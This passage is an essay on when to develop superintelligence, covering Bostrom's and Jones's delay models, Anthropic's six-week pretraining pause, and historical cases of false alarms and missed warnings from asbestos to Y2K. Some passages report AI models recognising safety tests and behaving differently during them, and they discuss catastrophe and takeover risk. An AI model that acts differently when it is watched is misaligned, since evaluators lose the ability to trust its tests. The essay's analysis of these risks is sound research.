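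The death rate matters just as much, and Bostrom's model sets it too high, which exaggerates the harm of waiting. The model uses an annual death rate of 2.5% to get a life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people. Most people alive today are young and will die decades from now, so a short delay would deprive far fewer of them of the chance of a longer life. With an initial risk of 20%, a one-year delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by 2.1 percentage points at Bostrom's death rate, but by only 0.6 points at the actual one. Safety research in the table would reduce a 20% risk by 2 points in the first year, so using the actual death rate could extend the wait from eight months to several years.

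Bostrom also considers when a pause would be most useful. Researchers can probably learn more about safety by studying the finished system than its weaker predecessors. In many of the models, developers should therefore move quickly until the system exists, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. This assumes that they can keep the system contained and resist the pressure to use it.

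Arrow and Fisher's argument also applies to testing during such a pause. Bostrom supposes that the true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and that a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk. Before any test, the average risk is 50%. One pass lowers the estimate to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. A planner who acts on the results does better than one who fixes the launch date in advance.

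AI systems may recognise these tests and behave differently during them. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's model Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time. If a system recognised half of Bostrom's tests and always passed those, one pass would lower the estimate only from 50% to about 40%, so waiting to run such tests would be worth much less.

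In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, critics objected that counting only existing people's welfare decides the answer in advance. They pointed out that existing people also want their children to live and humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that the paper works out what one moral perspective implies, and that he would not endorse that perspective overall. Other critics said that AI could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. This would make delay more attractive. If such an outcome were as bad as success is good, and every catastrophe took that form, a short delay would need to reduce risk only about half as much to be justified.

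### Counting future generations

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion about delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which considers everyone who might ever live. If humanity spreads through space, the number of future people could be so large that every second of delay means more than a hundred trillion fewer lives. Bostrom argued that this is mainly a reason to prioritize safety rather than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny share of that time, while an existential catastrophe would waste all of it.

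If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, a one-year delay loses one billionth of its value. The table applies the breakeven rule to this case and to the two death rates, assuming an initial risk of 20%.

| Whose benefits count | Share lost per year of delay | Fall in risk needed for a one-year delay | Delay justified by a one-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 2.1 points | 6 months |
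| People alive now, actual death rate | 0.8% | 0.6 points | 19 months |
| Everyone over a billion years | One billionth | 0.00000008 points | 12 million years |

The last figure is close to Bostrom's. *Astronomical Waste* estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Delay appears to sacrifice little value because the future is long and the calculation doesn't discount it, not because the future population is large. With a discount rate of 3% a year, postponing a vastly better future by one year would lose about 3% of its value, so the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is stricter than either requirement for people alive now. Many philosophers think it is wrong to give people less weight merely because they will be born later, but anyone who discounts the future this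 steeply can't use Bostrom's argument for patience.

Other dangers also shorten the acceptable delay. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar threats have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and that a safe superintelligence would end them. Waiting a year then loses, on average, a thousandth of the future instead of a billionth, so the wait is justified only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least about 0.08 percentage points. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses this kind of comparison to weigh the danger of launching an advanced AI system, and finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. It adds that selfish actors who want to survive should accept even more risk, which is worrying if they make the decision.

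On this view, a permanent ban is much worse than a long pause. If a one-year pause had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss from that chance would be about 1% of the future's value, or ten million times the loss from the year's delay itself. To be worthwhile, the pause would have to reduce risk by about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who cares mainly about future generations should therefore worry less about how long a pause lasts than about whether it will end. This assumes that a surviving civilisation would be worth having.

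### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones approaches the problem through living standards in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of the model, society decides how many years to run an AI that increases consumption but might kill everyone. When society switches the AI off, it keeps the consumption it has reached and the danger ends. Another year is worthwhile if

g > δ × v,

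where g is the annual growth rate, δ is the annual probability of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption.

Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. A common estimate for the United States is that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. The expected loss is then 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, though, an extra dollar matters less to them relative to staying alive. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

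How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, the utility of consumption c can be written as

u = 7 − 1/c,

with today's consumption set at 1. Utility is 6 today and 6.5 after consumption doubles. It can never reach 7, even with unlimited wealth. For this function v = 7c − 1, so v reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or 1.57 times today's level. At 10% growth, that takes four and a half years.

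| Curvature (γ) | Years of running AI | Final consumption, relative to today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Given the same facts about AI, a planner accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone if γ = 1, but only about one in 23 if γ = 2. Economists use values in this range for ordinary questions about saving and insurance, where the choice of γ matters much less, and nobody has data on how people value becoming 55 times richer.

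If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be 12% of a year's consumption from the start, and society shouldn't run the AI at all, whatever the value of γ.

Even unlimited wealth wouldn't justify a large risk of death if γ is 2 or more. Suppose an AI would either make everyone infinitely rich at once or kill them. When γ is 2, success raises utility from 6 to 7, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 7, or about 14%. When γ is 3, it is about 8%. People should accept every risk short of certain death only when γ is 1, because utility then has no upper limit.

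Longer lives change these results because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Suppose AI halves a death rate of 1% a year, and people discount the future by 1% a year. An ordinary life is then worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years, and the longer one is worth 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.01) = 67. People should accept a risk of up to 25% for the longer life, even if AI doesn't make them any richer. If AI also brings unlimited wealth and γ = 2, the limit is about 36%, compared with 14% for the wealth alone. Bostrom likewise notes that lower mortality greatly increases the total tolerable risk in Jones's model.

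Jones favours caution and Bostrom favours haste in large part because they expect different benefits from AI. Someone who expects mainly economic growth should be wary of even a small chance of extinction, while someone who expects a cure for ageing can accept a much larger risk. That changes if ordinary medicine or narrower AI tools could provide the cure without the danger, and Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would be a reason to wait longer.

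Jones's simplest version also assumes that society can stop the AI safely and that waiting doesn't make it safer. In a different model, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, growth can improve safety. As Bostrom summarises it, humanity can already build catastrophic weapons but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, so faster growth could shorten the most dangerous period.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

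On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a delay of the kind these models describe. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

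Amodei argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and is not fixed. In the breakeven rule, d depends on how developers use the time. A six-week delay could reduce the risk if engineers used it to secure the weights, but not if they only waited for a calendar date.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimated delay is short because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and running smaller experiments during the pause, so the postponed model may be better when training begins. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused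 For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time for later stages of their training anyway.

A pause by one developer also differs from a worldwide delay because other developers keep going. Suppose the leading company would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and its closest rival in 12 and a half. If the leader pauses for six weeks, the rival gets there first, and the capability arrives only two weeks later than it would have without the pause. Amodei describes American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Rodriguez points out that any company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its competitors, so none of them wants to be the first to do so.

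The small delay looks better under the breakeven rule. Suppose that the benefits of AI also arrive two and a half days late, and that they include an end to the 170,000 daily deaths. About 425,000 people would die during the delay. With an initial risk of 20%, the delay would be worthwhile for people alive now if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 24,000. If the whole world had stopped for six weeks, the reduction would have to exceed about 1 in 1,400. Anthropic may therefore get six weeks of safety work while delaying progress by only a few days.

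That is a good trade only if the work makes the world safer. Better security at one company does little to reduce the risk from a less careful rival, and the total risk could even rise if the pause helped such a rival take the lead. Outsiders also can't easily check what happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. It adds that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month.

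Requiring developers to wait before using new models for AI research would slow progress more. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that this would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone it by about two months. These rules have more effect because the wait recurs with each new model, and developers increasingly use AI to build its successors.

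National laws would still not cover China. Amodei argued in an earlier essay, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Qian found that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, which suggests that the condition might never be met. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives more reason for hope. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If so, an American slowdown would also slow China, and the worldwide delay could be longer than the current lead implies.

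Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, about 8% of the people alive at the start of the delay would die during it at current death rates. With an initial risk of 20%, the delay would be worthwhile for the people alive at the start if it brought the risk below about 13%. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, 22% would die, and even eliminating the risk wouldn't make up for those deaths. For someone who counts future generations equally, a ten-year delay would do almost no harm, as long as it did end in 2040.

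## Case histories: false alarms and missed warnings

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much danger it removes, and nobody has measured that for AI. For earlier technologies, several researchers have tried to count how often governments acted on false alarms (harms that were not real or were much smaller than feared) and how often they missed warnings about dangers that proved real. The counts differ greatly, mostly because the researchers started from different lists of cases.

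### Counting the errors

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of 14 histories of environmental and health hazards edited by Harremoës, Gee and colleagues. All 14 were missed warnings. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions but received none they considered suitable. A second volume, published in 2013, added cases such as leaded petrol and mercury. The agency chose that volume's topics on the advice of its editors and an advisory board, and assigned each one to authors already substantially involved in the subject. Histories chosen this way can show how governments come to miss warnings, but they can't show how often that happens.

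The 2013 volume also addresses the gap on false alarms, in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) was the basis for this work. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had called overregulation. They found 88 and checked each against reviews by scientific bodies. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent.

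| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution could create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the planting of extra maize as a precaution against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them is misplaced.

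The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. The list contains only precautions that critics had already attacked, and most of those came from four publications. Four in 88 is therefore how often the critics could prove their point, not how often precautions turn out to be needless. No one counted missed warnings by the same method, so we can't compare how often the two errors occur.

The number of false alarms also depends heavily on the standard of proof. If half of the 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless things that governments had regulated, there would be 20 false alarms instead of 4. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the criteria for a "real" risk were too loose. For example, Hansen and colleagues counted the lack of a known safe exposure as a reason to call a risk real, so even a nonexistent risk could qualify. Hansen and Tickner accept that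 other researchers might classify some cases differently.

The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complained on the Cambridge Network website that the review's definition of a false alarm excludes any scare that didn't lead to regulation. The group wrongly said that the review had listed the MMR vaccine as unsettled, but its criticism of the definition was fair. British health officials never restricted the vaccine, yet vaccination rates fell because the scare frightened parents. The number of regulations is therefore a poor measure of the harm false alarms do.

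According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had collected in a 1977 book. This was a better list to start from because the truth about many of the controversies was still unclear when the book was published. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a false-alarm rate of 42%. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government agents or campaigners, while hype in the press made no difference to how often warnings were right. Mazur counted warnings whether or not anyone acted on them, so the 42% isn't a rate of needless regulation.

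At the other extreme, an unpublished manuscript by Green (2011), *The Global Warming Alarm*, reports that all 26 environmental alarms it examined were wrong, and that governments did harm in 20 of the 23 cases where they acted. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Gelman (2013) checked two cases he knew about, including radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The manuscript codes the radon warning as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saves lives, but scientists believe it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Hansen and Tickner list radon as a real risk.

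Supporters and critics of putting risks first could each fill a long book with cases from the same record. Suppose governments received 1,000 warnings, of which 300 were true, and acted on half of the true ones and a fifth of the false ones. They would have failed to act on 150 real dangers and taken 140 needless precautions.

Acting on a false alarm can also be a reasonable decision. In early 1976 a flu virus resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19 infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated because of reports of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, which was more common among the vaccinated. By then doctors had reported 107 cases, including six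 deaths.

The 1968 pandemic had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. Spending $135 million to prevent a repeat made financial sense if the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%, assuming the vaccine would have prevented all of the loss. The states' spending and the lawsuits brought the final bill to roughly $225 million, which raises the threshold to about 6%. The spending was still a reasonable bet given what scientists believed about flu cycles at the time. The more serious criticism is that the advisory committee never properly discussed an adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. By some accounts, the director of the government's disease-control centre and a few committee members talked it over during a break and decided that distributing the stockpile would take too long. Some critics later blamed the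 lack of open discussion on the director's eagerness to act immediately.

### A century of warnings about asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said the nine others from his workroom were all dead. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906 and added that factories were now said to be controlling the dust. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

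By 1918 American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a British government study of 363 workers found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those with at least 20 years in the industry. That figure was probably too low, since the study left out anyone who had already quit through illness. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only part of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions in the next 37 years.

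Evidence linking asbestos to cancer came later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The factory's directors had tried to suppress the result. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and found earlier contact with asbestos in 45 of them. Some of the patients had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children. Britain's complete ban took effect in 1999.

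Commercial interest explains part of the delay, but asbestos diseases were also hard to study. They appear 10 to 40 years after someone first breathes the dust, so every study described the dustier factories of the past, and managers could always reply that conditions had improved. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Workers also took comfort from the healthy pensioners at the annual party, without counting those whom asbestos had killed.

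Gee and Greenberg estimate that asbestos is likely to cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over about 35 years. Worldwide, WHO's *Asbestos* (2024) estimates that exposure at work causes more than 200,000 deaths a year. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands by 2030. The study, written for the campaign group Greenpeace, assumes that builders could have switched materials in 1965. Substitutes existed for some uses by the 1940s and for most by the 1970s, so the earlier ban may have spared fewer people than the study estimates, but the number is unlikely to be trivial.

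Asbestos also had benefits. The Science History Institute's *The Disappearing Spoon* credits it with contributing to a 90% fall in American fire deaths during the period when builders used it almost everywhere. Better wiring, alarms and building codes must account for much of that fall. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered, though with little evidence that other materials couldn't replace it.

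The dispute still isn't over. An American court struck down a broad ban in 1991, two years after the government issued it. On November 19, 2026, the same court dismissed every challenge to a ban from 2024 on the one type still in use, as the lawyer Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, reports. It ruled that none of the challengers had proved a right to sue, and didn't consider whether the ban was justified. Elsewhere, mines still produced about 1.3 million tonnes of asbestos in 2023, according to UNEP's *What is asbestos?*

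### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

In 1921 Thomas Midgley and other researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* describes how workers at a New Jersey refinery suddenly went insane in October 1924, and five of them died. The companies diluted the compound about a thousand times in petrol, but experts such as Alice Hamilton of Harvard warned that spreading lead so widely would be a catastrophic mistake. Time's *Tetraethyl Lead*, a news report from the period, listed exhaust fumes as a possible hazard to the entire public.

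According to Needleman's *Clamped in a Straitjacket* (1997), production of leaded gasoline stopped for a while, and the Public Health Service called a meeting of scientists in 1925. A government committee then examined a few hundred drivers and garage workers over some months. It found no good reason for a ban but urged the government to keep studying the question. Industry-paid scientists did most of the later research. Executives also claimed there was no alternative to lead, which *Ethyl lead gas history* calls false. Fifty years passed before challenges from scientists, courts and regulators had any influence.

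The United States began cutting the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined catalytic converters. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in petrol fell by about half, and the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37%. This was strong evidence that car exhaust had been contaminating the whole population, but it came only after the precaution had begun. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

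In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each. The total is rough because they had to infer children's exposure before 1976 from records of petrol use, and because lead paint and pipes contributed some of the harm. A loss of 2.6 points is too small for a parent or teacher to notice in a single child.

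Midgley later helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which replaced toxic or flammable gases in refrigerators around 1930. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, break down in sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, when the damage was still a prediction. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, before researchers had settled what caused the hole. Rich countries had almost stopped making the gases by 1996.

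*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) estimated that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency expects the Montreal Protocol to prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Both figures depend on assumptions about what the world would have done without the treaty. In Newman's model, CFC production grows by 3% a year for decades, though consumers and companies would surely have reacted once sunburn became much worse.

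The first EEA volume treats even this case as a late lesson, since CFCs had been accumulating for over 40 years before anyone worked out what they did to ozone. But the treaty came 13 years after the theory, which was fast compared with the response to asbestos. It helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell the replacements. The treaty's members also met regularly and tightened its limits as the science improved. One class of replacements turned out to warm the climate, so in 2016 the members agreed to cut those too. Critics had once called the threat to the ozone layer a false alarm, which is why it is on Hansen and Tickner's list of 88.

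### When the precaution does harm

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's other reactors closed one by one, mostly for routine inspections, and did not reopen. By May 2012 none was running, and power companies were burning imported gas, oil and coal instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

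"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" compares the deaths caused by halting nuclear power in Japan after the Fukushima accident with those caused by the accident itself. Radiation killed almost nobody at the time, but about 1,200 people died as a result of the evacuation, many of them old and frail. The paper concludes that halting nuclear power killed more people than the accident did.

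One objection is that the shutdown didn't cause the whole price rise, since world fuel prices were high in those years and the yen later weakened. Deaths from the shutdown should also be compared with the future deaths it might have prevented, because it couldn't undo an accident that had already happened. To offset the lower estimate of 1,280 deaths, it would have had to prevent about one more Fukushima in four years. That seems unlikely, although a worse accident was possible. A full account would include the 150,000 or so people who had to leave their homes.

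The estimate also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which makes the shutdown look less harmful than it was. The total is uncertain, but the shutdown probably caused more deaths than it prevented. The government could have avoided some of them by subsidising heating or reopening the safest reactors early. The evacuation was also a precaution, and for some hospital patients it was clearly more dangerous than the radiation.

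Golden Rice is a harder case because the harm comes from people going without it. In 2000, its inventors announced that they had modified rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A long-standing estimate is that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for farming, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

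Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, used an option-value model to study the delay in introducing Golden Rice in India. They calculated that a decade of delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life, and that the delay made sense only if the government thought the rice would do at least $199 million of damage a year.

That estimate assumes the rice was ready to plant from the start, but the first version contained little beta-carotene, and breeders later abandoned a promising one because it grew badly. *Disembedding grain* (Stone and Glover 2017) describes how the breeders struggled to match the varieties that farmers already grew. Activists destroyed a field trial in 2013, but much of the delay was technical. Vitamin supplements were also reducing the deficiency in some countries, and nobody knew whether families would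 eat yellow rice. Still, if regulation caused only a tenth of the loss, that would be 140,000 years of life, and no comparable harm from the rice is known.

In March 2021 more than a dozen European countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. Three days after the largest suspensions, the European regulator announced that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of the countries soon resumed using it. *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19 disease* (Faranda et al., 2021) modelled the pause in France and Italy and found that, even on pessimistic assumptions about the clots, it would cause far more deaths than it prevented.

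But the countries didn't throw the doses away. If clinics caught up within weeks, the pause did much less harm than a model of lost vaccinations would predict. The clots were also real. By the end of March, British officials had counted 79 cases and 19 deaths after about 20 million doses. The Winton Centre at Cambridge calculated that where infections were low, vaccinating 100,000 people in their sixties would keep about 14 of them out of intensive care over 16 weeks and cause 0.2 serious clots. For people in their twenties, the figures were 0.8 and 1.1. Several governments eventually restricted the vaccine by age, which was better than stopping it or ignoring the clots.

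The pause may have done more damage through lost trust. In YouGov polls, the share of Germans who called the vaccine unsafe rose from 40% to 55%. However, news of the clots would have spread even without a pause, and in a Danish survey people remained just as willing to accept a COVID-19 vaccine in general.

### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would have read the year 2000 as 1900. By most estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. When January 1 came, very little went wrong, and many people decided the threat had been a hoax.

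The preparation paradox is that successful preparation removes the evidence that would have justified it. Suppose a real fault had an 80% chance of causing serious failures if nobody repaired anything, and a 5% chance after repairs. If the danger was imaginary, there would be no failures in either case. After repairs, a New Year without serious failures is then only 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely if the danger was imaginary as if it was real, so it is almost no evidence of a false alarm. Without repairs, it would be 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, times as likely, which would be strong evidence.

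Resources' *On Prophecies of Environmental Doom* makes a similar point about air pollution. Dire warnings led to federal controls in 1970. Those controls are the main reason American cities have cleaner air, and the cleaner air can make the warnings look foolish.

Anyone can claim that their efforts prevented a disaster, so defenders of a precaution need separate evidence. There is some for the year 2000 computer bug. Engineers found real faults when they set clocks forward. At a Chrysler factory, for example, the security system locked the doors. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that nobody had fixed properly gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's syndrome.

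The economist John Quiggin argued that countries such as Italy had prepared much less for the Y2K bug and suffered hardly more. They may have benefited from software that others had already repaired, but the comparison still suggests that organisations spent too much on minor systems that they could have fixed after a failure. Vaccination can't explain why the feared swine flu outbreak of 1976 didn't happen, because the virus failed to appear anywhere in the world, including in countries that hadn't vaccinated against it.

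### How the cases differ

| Case | Could people reverse the mistake? | When the harm became visible | Who bore most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Not for those who had breathed it | After 10 to 40 years | Workers and their families |
| Leaded petrol | Blood lead fell, but much of the damage to children is lasting | Days in refineries, decades outside | Children |
| CFCs | Yes, over several decades | 11 years after the first warning | People worldwide, mostly in the future |
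| Japan's reactors | Yes, but restarts were slow | Only in later statistics | Probably older people in cold homes |
| Golden Rice | Approval remains possible | Only in models | Poor children |
| Vaccine pause | Yes, within days or weeks | Only in models | People still waiting for a dose |

Other things being equal, caution is the better choice because governments can usually lift a needless precaution but can't remove asbestos fibres from people's lungs. But needless precautions can also do permanent harm, since people may die while they are in force, and restrictions tend to remain after the reasons for them have gone. Most of Japan's surviving reactors were still closed ten years after the Fukushima accident. The vaccine pause did little lasting damage, largely because a regulator had to report within days.

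People can get feedback sooner by tracking harm systematically. Officials discovered a clot that affected about four people in a million because doctors had a system for reporting side effects. Deane pointed out in 1898 that proving less obvious harm to workers would take reliable statistics on their deaths or health, but the first health study of asbestos workers didn't appear until 1930.

In Nesse's smoke detector example, the same person puts up with the false alarms and escapes the fire. In these cases, the people who decided how much caution to take almost never bore the consequences of both kinds of mistake. Asbestos companies kept the profits while workers got the cancers, and well-fed opponents of Golden Rice lost nothing when it stayed off the market. Decision-makers erred towards whichever mistake would harm other people rather than themselves, and that pattern fits the cases better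 than a general bias towards either fear or optimism.

### What the record leaves out

These cases are all famous, and people tend to remember extreme cases. Historians rarely write about a chemical that a company tested, found slightly toxic and quietly dropped. The cases are therefore useful for learning how errors happen, but nearly useless for estimating how common those errors are.

Forgone benefits are especially easy to overlook. A mesothelioma diagnosis points to asbestos, but no death certificate records that a rice farmers didn't plant could have prevented the death. Economists could find the deaths in Japan only because they had detailed records of prices and temperatures. There are probably many more harmful false alarms than anyone has listed. But the harm from some missed warnings is just as hard to see, such as the loss of 2.6 IQ points.

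Human extinction would leave no one to record it. Imagine 200 planets that each adopt a powerful technology. It is harmless on 100 of them, and on each of the other 100 it has a 90% chance of killing everyone. About 110 planets survive, and historians on all of them count zero extinctions, including those on the ten or so dangerous planets that were lucky. Philosophers disagree about what a survivor should infer. Some point out that 100 of the 110 surviving planets were safe, so survival is evidence of safety. Others reply that nobody could have observed anything else. On either view, the historians' count of zero is not a measured frequency of extinction. Near misses and smaller disasters are more informative because people survive to study them.

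### What carries over to AI

Action on asbestos was delayed because evidence of harm came from older factories, and managers could correctly reply that newer ones had less dust. This problem could be worse for AI. Developers replace their models within months, so by the time researchers have studied the effects of one, its developer can reply that the latest version has fixed the fault. But a newer model is usually more capable, and may be more dangerous even if it has fewer known faults.

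The vaccine case suggests that a system for reporting incidents should be in place before an AI model is released. With good reports, a regulator could restrict one ability or one group of users, as governments restricted the vaccine by age, and leave the model otherwise available. The ozone treaty and Japan's reactors suggest fixing in advance when officials will review a restriction and what evidence would change it. If a developer spends months on safeguards and its model then causes no disaster, it will be hard to tell whether the safeguards were necessary, so developers should record the faults they find and fix.

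Mazur's test of looking at where a warning came from is harder to apply to AI, because much of the research on AI's dangers comes from the companies that build it. They have the best access to the models and a financial interest in the results. The leaded-petrol industry was in a similar position for decades, which is a good reason to fund independent research early.

None of these error rates (4 in 88, 13 in 31 or 26 in 26) can be used as the chance that a warning about AI is false, because each depends on which cases were included in the list. The physical cases also differ from AI in ways that matter for control. Some AI models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which asbestos can't do. A developer also can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a clinic can stop giving a vaccine the same day.

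The success with CFCs depended on replacements that cooled food just as well. Frontier AI, like CFCs, comes from a few companies, but much of its danger comes from the same general abilities that make it useful. An agreement to limit the most powerful systems would be much easier to reach if narrower tools could provide most of the medical and scientific benefits, but nobody yet knows how much of those benefits they can provide.

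## The case for pairing risk reduction with work toward the best outcomes

The chemists who replaced CFCs were preventing harm to the atmosphere and weren't expected to improve it. Some philosophers and nonprofit groups think that people preparing for powerful new technologies should work toward the best outcomes as well as prevent harm, and they have developed a vocabulary for this work.

### Catastrophe and eucatastrophe

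Bostrom's standard definition of an existential catastrophe covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a case that this definition handles badly. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and people have only a slight chance of ever escaping it. The takeover looks like an existential catastrophe, but if people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the problem by defining their terms through expected value:

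- An existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.
- An existential eucatastrophe is an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before.
- Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

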